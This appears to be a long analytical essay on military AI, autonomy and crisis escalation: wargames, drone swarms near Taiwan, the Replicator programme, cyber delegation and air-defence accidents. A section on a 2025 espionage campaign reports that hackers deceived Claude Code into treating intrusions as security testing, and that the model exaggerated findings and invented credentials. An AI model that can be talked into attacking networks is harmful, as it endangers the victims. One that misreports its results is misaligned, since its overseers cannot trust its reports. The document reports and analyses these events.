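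The players also raised or lowered their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. This is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, which forces the other driver to swerve, but only if they see it happen. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside, and that the difference may be just a checkbox on a screen. When China only watched the exercise, the signal may have worked or it may have made no impression.

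RAND also thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Software may mistake a fleet pulling back to show restraint for one moving into a better firing position.

All this comes from one game, which had no comparison group and might have ended differently with other players. To find out whether speed caused the escalation, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with fast machines in some runs and slow ones in others. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) came closer to this in early 2023. *Algorithmic Stability* describes how CSIS put people with at least ten years' experience in national security through crisis games designed as a randomised trial, varying how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. The trial can separate the effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI from the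 effect of who is playing, but it does not vary the speed of the weapons.

Individual games can also produce conflicting results. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states made nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war, which surprised the organisers.

Wong made a modest claim for games, quoting Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. The one-ship blockade is a good example. The game showed that a crisis could go wrong in this way, but not how likely that is.

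### From flash crash to flash war

Altmann and Sauer, who belong to a group that campaigns for arms control on military robots, describe a faster route to war, in which two swarms of armed drones operate close together during a political crisis. Each swarm would have to react to an attack within a fraction of a second or risk destruction, so the software has to decide. If it mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a fault makes one drone turn suddenly, one swarm fires and the other fires back. Neither side can rehearse this without the other's software.

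Their evidence that programs can drive each other to absurd results comes from commerce. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that each set a price based on the other's, and the price of an out-of-print biology textbook rose to $23.7 million within weeks. Both programs were following their owners' instructions. No harm followed, because nobody bought the book and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

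The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 left far less time for that. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), American regulators traced it to one large investor's automated sale of $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value followed an index of leading shares. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, took some of the contracts and soon began selling them too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, citing the official report, says the price fell by about 3% between 2.41 and 2.44 in the afternoon. Then, in about fifteen seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were passing the same contracts among themselves as the price dropped. According to *Flash Crash report released*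 (2010), an automatic mechanism at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and the market recovered.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, used the crash to explain what he calls a "flash war". He noted in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and battlefields do not. Altmann and Sauer explain that battlefields lack them because nobody has the authority over states that an exchange has over its traders.

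The analogy is weaker for weapons that have to move. A trading program can send an order at almost no cost and reverse it a moment later, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of ammunition. Two swarms might destroy each other in minutes, but ministers would then have to decide what to do next. That would create a pause of a kind, though they might badly misjudge what had happened. Cyber operations have fewer such physical limits. Fukuda lists automatic cyber defence among the systems that have to work without people, because waiting for a human decision would defeat the purpose, and he warns that a cyber counterattack can cause serious escalation.

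Despite these risks, armed forces would find it difficult to go slower. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a rival whose machines decide faster, even if they decide badly, puts everyone else under pressure to keep up. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, acknowledged this pressure in 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except where events move faster than human reactions, but might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

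Altmann and Sauer also think that swarms make a deliberate attack more attractive, because they are cheap, spare the attacker's soldiers and are hard to defend against. Swarms therefore lower a as well as raising b. If a falls to 10 while b is 200, the threshold is 0.05, and a government might attack on a one-in-twenty suspicion. Altmann and Sauer limit their argument about escalation to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons.

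### How speed could steady a crisis

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, reached mixed conclusions on the subject in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". According to Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020), speed could tempt a government to strike first, but doubts about its own weapons, and about how the enemy had programmed the weapons that would respond, could hold it back. In remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz added that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker victory or quicker defeat.

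Such doubts can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose a government with fast weapons (a = 20, b = 200) thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its first strike will fail and leave it as badly off as if it had been hit first. The expected loss from striking now is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 200 = 65, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.33, which is higher than it was before either side had fast weapons. If the government thinks the chance of failure is only 2%, the threshold rises to only about 0.12.

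The danger therefore depends on how far leaders trust the technology. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to trust a new system too much at first and too little after some disappointments, until experience brings their trust into line with its performance. He considers the first period the most dangerous. He also thinks the nuclear powers least sure that their weapons would survive an attack will take the greatest risks with AI. In terms of the threshold, the governments with the highest b would be most tempted to automate.

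The main argument on the other side is better warning. Suppose a government believes there is a 5% chance of attack. Its radar detects 90% of real attacks, but when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 10% of the time. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way rises to about 32%, which is above both thresholds in the original example. If the government has time to check a second, independent sensor of the same quality, and that sensor detects nothing, the chance falls back to 5% and the government can wait. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch sooner could allow more time for this kind of deliberation. Faster missiles shorten that time, so the effect on stability depends on whether warning or attack improves more.

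Forces that can survive a first strike also help, because they reduce b. A country that keeps its drones in hundreds of scattered containers loses much less to a surprise attack than one that keeps them at two air bases. If b falls from 200 to 50, the threshold rises to 0.4. AI could undermine this by finding hidden forces, but Horowitz doubts it will do so easily. To destroy a country's mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them.

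It is less clear that losing machines instead of people makes war less likely. RAND's rule reasonably assumes that this change weakens the urge to retaliate. But if the change halves both a and b, the threshold stays the same. If an attacker can use only machines while the victim's bases are full of people, a falls further than b and a first strike becomes more attractive. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* models a confrontation between major powers over a third country and finds that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing economic costs and increasing political benefits. The model gives reasons to expect these effects but does not show that they will occur.

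Automated staff work could also give leaders more time. If a government has twelve hours to answer a move and its staff need ten to prepare the options, the leaders have two hours to think. Software that does the staff work in one hour would leave them eleven. But if their commanders act after three hours instead, the leaders still have only two hours to think, and a rival that expects this will hurry too.

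No war has yet tested these arguments. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that militaries had only begun to use AI in nuclear systems, and that there was too little evidence to settle the question there. The Cold War provides some indirect evidence. Caitlin Talmadge, whose work Grauer also reviews, studied that period's new nuclear, targeting and command technologies and found that they rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves. More often, they accelerated pressures that came from political and military decisions. The RAND game fits that finding fairly well, because China had set out to dominate the region before any machine fired.

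Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" under which governments would share information about deployed systems that use machine learning. It would be modelled on the Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. The agreement could not stop a clash that lasts seconds, but it might help governments work out afterwards whether a system had malfunctioned or followed orders.

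### Waiting for allies

Integrated deterrence requires more people to agree. This need not matter much before a crisis, when allies and government departments can spend months settling how they would answer a blockade. Their threat can start to deter as soon as they announce it. Once fighting starts, though, they have to agree on what has happened and how to respond while the other side keeps acting.

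After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO's 19 members took about a day to invoke their mutual-defence clause for the first time, and almost three more weeks to confirm that it applied. That was quick for 19 governments responding to an undisputed attack, but it would be far too slow for a fight between drones, and a case like the one-ship blockade would give them more to argue about. In the RAND game, the allies lost the initiative because they kept people in charge of decisions, and governments that also had to consult each other would be even slower.

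Allies could save time by agreeing on responses in advance. Japan and the United States might decide, for example, to sink any vessel that shoots down their patrol drones. The response would be fast, and a rival would probably believe the threat. But in the game, such an agreement would have committed them to sinking a submarine, the step that caused the first deaths, without anyone considering at the time whether the loss of a drone justified killing the crew.

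Automatic weapons also create a problem for alliances. The United States says that its defence treaty with Japan covers the Senkakus. If a Japanese warship there had its defences on automatic and shot down a Chinese aircraft by mistake, the United States could be drawn into a war that no American had chosen. Each ally therefore has an interest in how the other sets the weapons on its ships.

Uncrewed forces may also affect allies and enemies differently. RAND reported that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not make the United States look less committed to an ally's security. That would suit Washington, because drones are cheaper and easier to lose. But judging from the game, crewed forces may be better at deterring an attack. During the Cold War, the few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but killing them would have made it very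 hard for Washington to stay out of the war. A squadron of drones might reassure Japan without deterring China in the same way.

The civilian parts of integrated deterrence move more slowly than the military ones. Software can respond to a cyberattack in milliseconds and a ship can fire in seconds, but governments need days to agree on sanctions, which then take months to hurt the attacker. An attacker would therefore face mainly armed force in the first hours of a crisis.

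Grauer also reviews an article by Jacquelyn Schneider, who argues that crises are especially unstable when forces depend on centralised information systems that an enemy can attack. Both sides then have a reason to strike first, the owner because it fears losing the network and the enemy because it sees a chance to disable it. Networks without a vulnerable centre are safer, which supports the 2022 strategy's emphasis on resilience. Linking every sensor to every shooter could therefore weaken crisis stability if it made forces faster but left them dependent on a few critical points.

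## Competition with China: drones for a Taiwan war and AI-run hacking

RAND's players used uncrewed ships and aircraft in a simulated war with China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to buy such machines for use in a possible real war. The Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. CSET's *Replicator*, a commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, quotes Hicks as calling mass China's biggest advantage. China could bring more ships, missiles and troops to a war over Taiwan. The United States could not build enough warships in two years to change that, but it might be able to build enough drones.

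In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history published in June 2026, Hicks and Sherman insist that Replicator was about more than drones, because Hicks also wanted to show that the Pentagon could buy things quickly. The Pentagon usually takes one to two years to match a commander's need to a product, but the Replicator team did it in about three months. Replicator's speed was therefore mainly in buying, but weapons of this type also change how fast people have to decide in battle.

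### The "hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait

To take Taiwan by force, China would have to carry an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A transport ship travelling at 28 kilometres an hour would take more than four and a half hours to cross, and the fleet would have to repeat the trip for weeks to keep the army supplied. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". He hoped to make the invaders miserable for a month, which would give him time for everything else.

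Choi's *US Navy confirms drone ‘hellscape’ for use against PLA in Taiwan Strait* describes a planned mix of drone boats, underwater drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. (The PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is China's armed forces.) This is deterrence by denial, and much of it depends on exhausting the Chinese fleet's defences. A Chinese Type 052D destroyer has 64 missile tubes. If each tube holds one interceptor and the crew fire two at each drone, 32 drones will use up all the ship's interceptors, even if every drone is shot down. A large anti-ship missile would then face a much weaker defence.

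Shooting down the drones would also cost China money. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted an opponent to spend far more on each interceptor than the drone had cost. The Pentagon also wanted to spread its fighting power over many cheap machines, because an enemy can cripple a fleet by sinking a few expensive ships.

The Chinese destroyer's crew could save their missiles and use guns, jammers or cheap interceptor drones instead. The attacking drones' small warheads can wreck a radar or a landing craft but will rarely sink a large ship.

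Distance may be the biggest problem. The Switchblade 600, one of the first weapons chosen for Replicator, flies about 40 kilometres, and the American bases on Guam are some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the chosen systems have enough range for the Pacific and can withstand its weather. Short-range drones would help only if they were already on Taiwan, on nearby islands or aboard ships when the invasion began. Storing them on Japanese or Philippine islands would require those governments' consent and put the drones within easy reach of a Chinese first strike. That would give China a reason to attack early unless the owners scattered and hid them.

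### Why jamming and numbers favour autonomy

A pilot can fly a radio-controlled drone only while the link holds, and an invading fleet would jam every link it could. Ukraine's forces have found two main ways around jamming. Some of their drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming but limits their range to a few tens of kilometres. Others carry software that keeps following the pilot's chosen target after the link fails.

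The second method still lets a person choose the target if the link lasts until the target is in view. But a drone boat might lose contact two hours before it meets the fleet, so its commander has to decide before launch whether it should then turn back or attack whatever matches a description in its memory. Turning back would let China defeat the whole swarm by jamming, while attacking would leave the final choice of target to software.

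Large numbers of drones have a similar effect even when every link works. Suppose one supervisor watches 50 drones, each of which finds a possible target every ten minutes. The supervisor gets five requests a minute, which leaves 12 seconds for each. A swarm of 2,000 drones would need 40 such supervisors. To allow two minutes for each decision, the Pentagon would need 400, or one for every five drones, and would lose much of the saving in personnel.

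Officials told the Associated Press in 2023 that humans would always be in control. But experts quoted in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) expected faster data processing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially if armed forces used swarms. The number of drones involved supports the experts' view. Replicator's second round of purchases, which Hicks approved in 2024, also emphasized software that lets different kinds of drones work together.

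Identifying targets would be harder in the strait than it is for a warship defending itself against missiles. The strait is one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and the PLA has practised landings with civilian car ferries. A drone's camera may not be able to distinguish a ferry full of tanks, which is a lawful target, from an identical ferry full of passengers, which is not. Commanders could reduce the danger by warning civilian ships out of an area and allowing the drones to attack only there, for a few hours. They would then exercise real judgment, but about an area of sea rather than each ship, and well before the attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons governs how much of the choice of targets commanders may leave to the software.

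### From Replicator to a new command

Replicator's first phase had a budget of about $1 billion over two years, and the first systems reached troops in May 2024. The deadline passed in August 2025. T.S. Allen, who ran the effort until that summer, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified. Hicks and Sherman write that the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025, but that they cannot say whether it met its goal.

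It almost certainly missed the deadline. That matters for deterrence, because fighting an invasion fleet could use up a few hundred drones within days. It may not matter much for procurement reform, since the production lines exist and Congress put more money into similar weapons in July 2025.

The Pentagon moved Replicator to a new body within Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). It then requested $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million for 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The rest depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. In September the group's director said he did not know whether the money would come, according to Breaking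 Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026).

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star command for uncrewed systems. Stockpiled drones do not deter an adversary if no unit has trained with them. Committee officials told reporters that they had drawn on Replicator, which had shown them that someone must turn drones into usable forces and get these to commanders in a coherent way, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

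On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of an army or a navy. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, would prepare the command. Hegseth named the team after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger, heavily armoured French army.

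The team's leaders set its deadlines in a memo of 30 November, published two days later in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They promised guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no law.

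Delegation may get around a missing law, but it does not provide funding. The command's start-up funds are also to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). The day after the November elections, *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress* (Myers, 2026) listed the command among projects that could crumble without funding. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange". This mission concerns production and adaptation and does not settle who may let a swarm pick its own targets.

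### What Chinese officers hope for and fear

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is as central as computer networks were in the previous era and engines in the one before. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

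PLA theorists mainly hope AI will let them decide faster than the opponent. If a Chinese headquarters can understand a battle and issue orders in five minutes while its opponent needs twenty, the opponent's orders will fit a situation that no longer exists. The theorists also see war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, networks and weapons, and want AI to find the few points whose loss would paralyse the other side. Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the PLA, reported in 2017 that some Chinese officers expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow.

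AI has another attraction for the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979. PLA publications use the slogan "five incapables" to criticize commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software might help such officers, but an officer who is bad at judging a situation will probably also be bad at noticing that a program has misjudged it.

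Many Chinese specialists share such doubts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, draws on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Their writers worried that the PLA had too little combat data, that its networks and sensors were vulnerable, and that nobody had tested the systems well enough for commanders to trust them. The PLA's newspaper argued in early 2025 that AI should assist commanders, not replace them.

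The PLA faces a political difficulty that Western armed forces do not. It belongs to the Communist Party, its commanders share authority with political commissars, and Xi has removed many senior generals since 2023. This system tries to prevent subordinates from acting on their own, which is what a drone swarm does when it loses contact and keeps fighting. On the other hand, AI could strengthen central command by letting leaders in Beijing follow a battle closely and send detailed orders, and software has no political ambitions. Central control would work until the Americans jammed the links, and then Chinese commanders would face the same choice as the owner of the drone boat.

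These writings are limited evidence, because most come from academies and research institutes, and the writers may be trying to win funding or please a superior. They also do not show what a Chinese warship's software is allowed to do without human approval. Still, Chinese officers have found many of the same reasons for caution as American officers, and this casts some doubt on RAND's game, in which China left more decisions to machines than its opponents did.

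### Does each side speed up because the other does?

Officials in Washington often say that the United States must move faster because China is doing so, and Chinese strategists say the same in reverse. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson devised a way of thinking about such claims between the world wars. In simplified form, he wrote one side's arms build-up as

change in x = k × y + g − a × x

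Here x is how far one side has gone and y is how far its rival has gone. k is how strongly the first side reacts to the rival, and a is how much cost and caution slow it down. g covers everything else that pushes it forward, such as ambition, new technology or lessons from other wars. The rival has a matching equation.

The claim that each side speeds up because of the other implies that k is large. If a is 1 and g is 10 for both sides, each would settle at 10 if neither reacted to the other (k = 0). If k is 0.5, each settles at 20, so reaction accounts for half of the build-up. If k is 0.9, each settles at 100, and reaction accounts for nine-tenths.

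There is good evidence that k is above zero. Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's numbers, and Hicks and Sherman attribute their urgency to the PLA's modernisation. On the Chinese side, Kania found that PLA strategists had studied American plans for AI closely and feared falling a generation behind. Chinese state television broadcast a segment on Replicator, including a hologram of Hicks, within days of the announcement. A year later it broadcast a half-hour programme about the alleged "conspiracy".

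But the timing often suggests that neither country was mainly reacting to the other. China had made AI a military priority years before Replicator. Chinese commentators called Replicator "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy", which would not help justify an urgent response, though state media may not reflect what the PLA thinks. The war in Ukraine drove much of the American effort, and Hegseth drew on its lessons when he announced the new command. The $54.6 billion request also came only months after a defence strategy that, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, neither calls China a strategic competitor nor stresses long-term competition with it.

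The claim is therefore partly true. It explains the direction of both programmes better than their pace, and it is weakest on human control. Both sides are buying machines that could act alone, but no public evidence shows that either has let a particular weapon fire without approval because the other did. If g is large, one government's promise of restraint would slow the other less than a simple arms-race account implies.

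The Chinese reaction is also relevant to whether Replicator deterred China. Hicks and Sherman write that they announced its purpose and timetable partly to deter China, and kept the details secret so that the PLA could not steal or counter them. This was a reasonable compromise, but it left Beijing free to believe that the drones would never arrive. When the deadline came, American officials would not say how many drones they had, which gave Beijing little reason to think otherwise.

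### The espionage campaign of 2025

The two countries' hackers are at work every day, and they do not have to build ships or move them into position first. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. That November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

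The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. It tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims.

The company estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People picked the targets and then made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. They approved the move from scouting a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and the final list of what to take. At one stage, according to the report, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

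These operators had more time than a drone supervisor with 12 seconds, and they could refuse. They also made the decisions to escalate themselves and left the steps in between to the model. Their checks were useful because the model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. A false password wastes an hour of a spy's time, but sabotage software that misidentifies the network it has entered could cut off a hospital's electricity.

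The campaign matters mainly because of the labour it saved. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, so a government that once had to choose its targets carefully can try many more. At four to six human decisions per target, a campaign against 30 targets needs only 120 to 180 decisions in all.

Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces needed to check its account. The company also corrected an early statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands in total, often several per second. Beijing regularly rejects accusations of hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, but it gained little from revealing that spies had used its own product. Its admission that the model invented results also makes the account more believable.

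Evidence from 2026 suggests that state hackers have widely adopted AI, though usually under closer human control. In February Google reported that government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using its Gemini model to research targets, write deceptive messages and improve code. One group linked to China had asked it to analyse weaknesses and plan tests against particular American targets. Google had not yet seen any of these groups make a breakthrough, but models have improved a great deal since. In September Defense One reported that Russia was using American-built AI to make cyberattack bots.

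Defenders have little time to contain an intrusion. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that criminal hackers in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the same network, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. People can't confer in 27 seconds, so software has to isolate the infected machine and people decide afterwards whether it was right. Automatic isolation is easy to justify because a mistake only leaves an office without a computer for an afternoon, whereas striking back at the attacker's network is a much more serious step.

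### Permission in advance

American cyber forces once needed slow approvals for such steps. A directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required departments to consult each other and the president to approve operations with serious consequences. One reason for caution was that operations could affect allies. In 2016 officials argued at length over whether to warn allied governments before the military deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers in their countries. Commanders complained that targets disappeared during such discussions.

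President Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The text is secret, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. In August 2018, Congress also authorised Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to act in foreign networks against active and continuing campaigns by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Biden administration reportedly revised the memorandum but kept the delegation.

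Cyber Command soon used its new freedom. On the day of the November 2018 elections, it cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, according to the Washington Post.

Like the advance decisions in the Pentagon's targeting manual, delegation saves time by having officials decide beforehand which opponents, targets and effects are acceptable. A commander later decides whether a case fits. This does not necessarily make the judgment worse. Cyber operations often take months to prepare, so planners have time to consider the consequences, and one responsible commander may decide better than a committee in which every member has a veto. But officials may be unable to act on what they learn later. For example, a diplomat who knows that Beijing is about to make a concession may have no chance to ask for a delay.

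AI agents would put more strain on this arrangement. When officials approve an operation by a human team, they can expect the team to take a limited number of steps and to stop if something looks odd. An agent may take thousands of steps in a day, including some that nobody foresaw. Even if officials gave every required approval, the operation fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition unless someone understood both the policy and the software.

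### Misreading an intrusion

In February 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and kept access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. In October 2025 China's security ministry accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, on which communications, finance and power supply depend.

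Each government describes its opponent's intrusions as preparation for attack. Either may be right, but an intrusion alone seldom proves its purpose, so the victim has to guess. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains that the same access can serve espionage, sabotage or defence, since states also break into foreign networks to learn what attacks are coming.

AI-run hacking makes it more likely that officials will mistake an unrelated intrusion for part of a crisis. Suppose American defenders discover a serious Chinese intrusion once every ten weeks on average. They then have about a 10% chance of finding at least one in any given week of a crisis over Taiwan. If AI lets Chinese hackers attempt ten times as many intrusions, and discoveries rise in proportion, that chance rises to about 63%. The intrusion may be years old and have nothing to do with the crisis, but officials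 who find it that week will naturally suspect a connection.

Years of hacking between the United States and China have so far led to indictments, sanctions and angry statements, but not to military retaliation. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. The restraint may also be partly because investigations took months, which gave tempers time to cool. If software launched a counterattack within a minute of an intrusion, past restraint would be a poor guide to the risk of escalation.

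China may also have wanted the United States to notice some of its access. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The American side took this as a warning. If it was one, it was a poorly communicated attempt at cost imposition, because the remarks were so vague that the Americans had to work out among themselves whether they had heard a threat.

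Talking would help in such cases. The two governments have reached an understanding about human control of nuclear weapons, but they have no equivalent for automated cyber operations. The 2026 defence strategy promises more contact with the PLA, which CSIS notes would reverse the first Trump administration's policy of limiting it. But contact helps only if both sides take part, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take Lloyd Austin's call.

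## Air defence: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries of 2003

Air-defence crews have worked since the 1980s with machines as fast as those that guard computer networks. The two main American systems are Aegis, which the Navy carries on its larger warships, and Patriot, which the Army operates from trucks. Both can detect, track, identify and fire at a target by themselves while a person watches. In 1988 an Aegis crew misread largely accurate data and shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. Patriot crews killed three airmen on their own side in 2003 after accepting wrong data from their system.

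### Seven minutes over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, reported in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare what the Aegis combat system recorded with what the crew believed.

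| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | Aircraft 87 km away, sending a civilian identification code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10.20 | 63 km, climbing through 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10.21 | 54 km, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters it would fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turned away |
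| 10.22 | 37 km, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held his fire |
| 10.23 | 30 km, 11,230 feet | A crewman reported that the aircraft was descending, and Rogers decided to fire |
| 10.24 | 19 km, 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles |

The false military code probably came from a plane on the ground. Warships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which a device on the aircraft answers with a code. The supervisor's console picked up answers from a set distance, which did not change as the aircraft moved. He left the distance set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had flown on. Unusual atmospheric conditions that morning could have let the ship receive a parked military aircraft's answer. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track, but the supervisor announced it and the crew began to speak of an F-14.

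The petty officer who passed on track data then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected information that did not fit. Fogarty also thought he might have confused the figures for distance and altitude. The captain's adviser on air threats repeated the reports without checking the display in front of him. Three other members of the crew also thought the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether any of them reached that view independently.

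Rogers was mainly watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books fell off the desks. The large screens in front of him showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but not changes in its altitude, so he relied on what people told him. When one officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought Rogers had really had less than a minute to decide.

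Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one had not answered any warning. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless, which supports Fogarty's conclusion, but the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

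The airliner's silence was weak evidence of hostility. The Vincennes sent its warnings on distress frequencies and addressed them to an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14". The pilot was busy with his departure and probably was not listening, and if he was, he might not have realised that the warnings were meant for him. The crews had little experience to prepare them for this, because only two of the 150 aircraft that American ships in the Gulf had challenged in the previous month were airliners.

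Officials at first repeated the crew's beliefs to the public. Crowe said the plane had been diving, had flown at more than 500 miles per hour and had left its air corridor. Fogarty found all three statements wrong, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry, in which the armed forces were judging themselves, found no negligence, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Four years later he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, although its crew had said in their warnings that it was in international waters.

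Some historians think Iran's leaders mistook the shooting for a deliberate sign that the United States was entering the war. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the attack.

### The Patriots in Iraq

The United States and its allies took about 60 Patriot units to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that the units did this well. They fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, destroyed at least eight, and suffered no damage from any of them.

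But the Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard, and an American F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it, though nobody was hurt.

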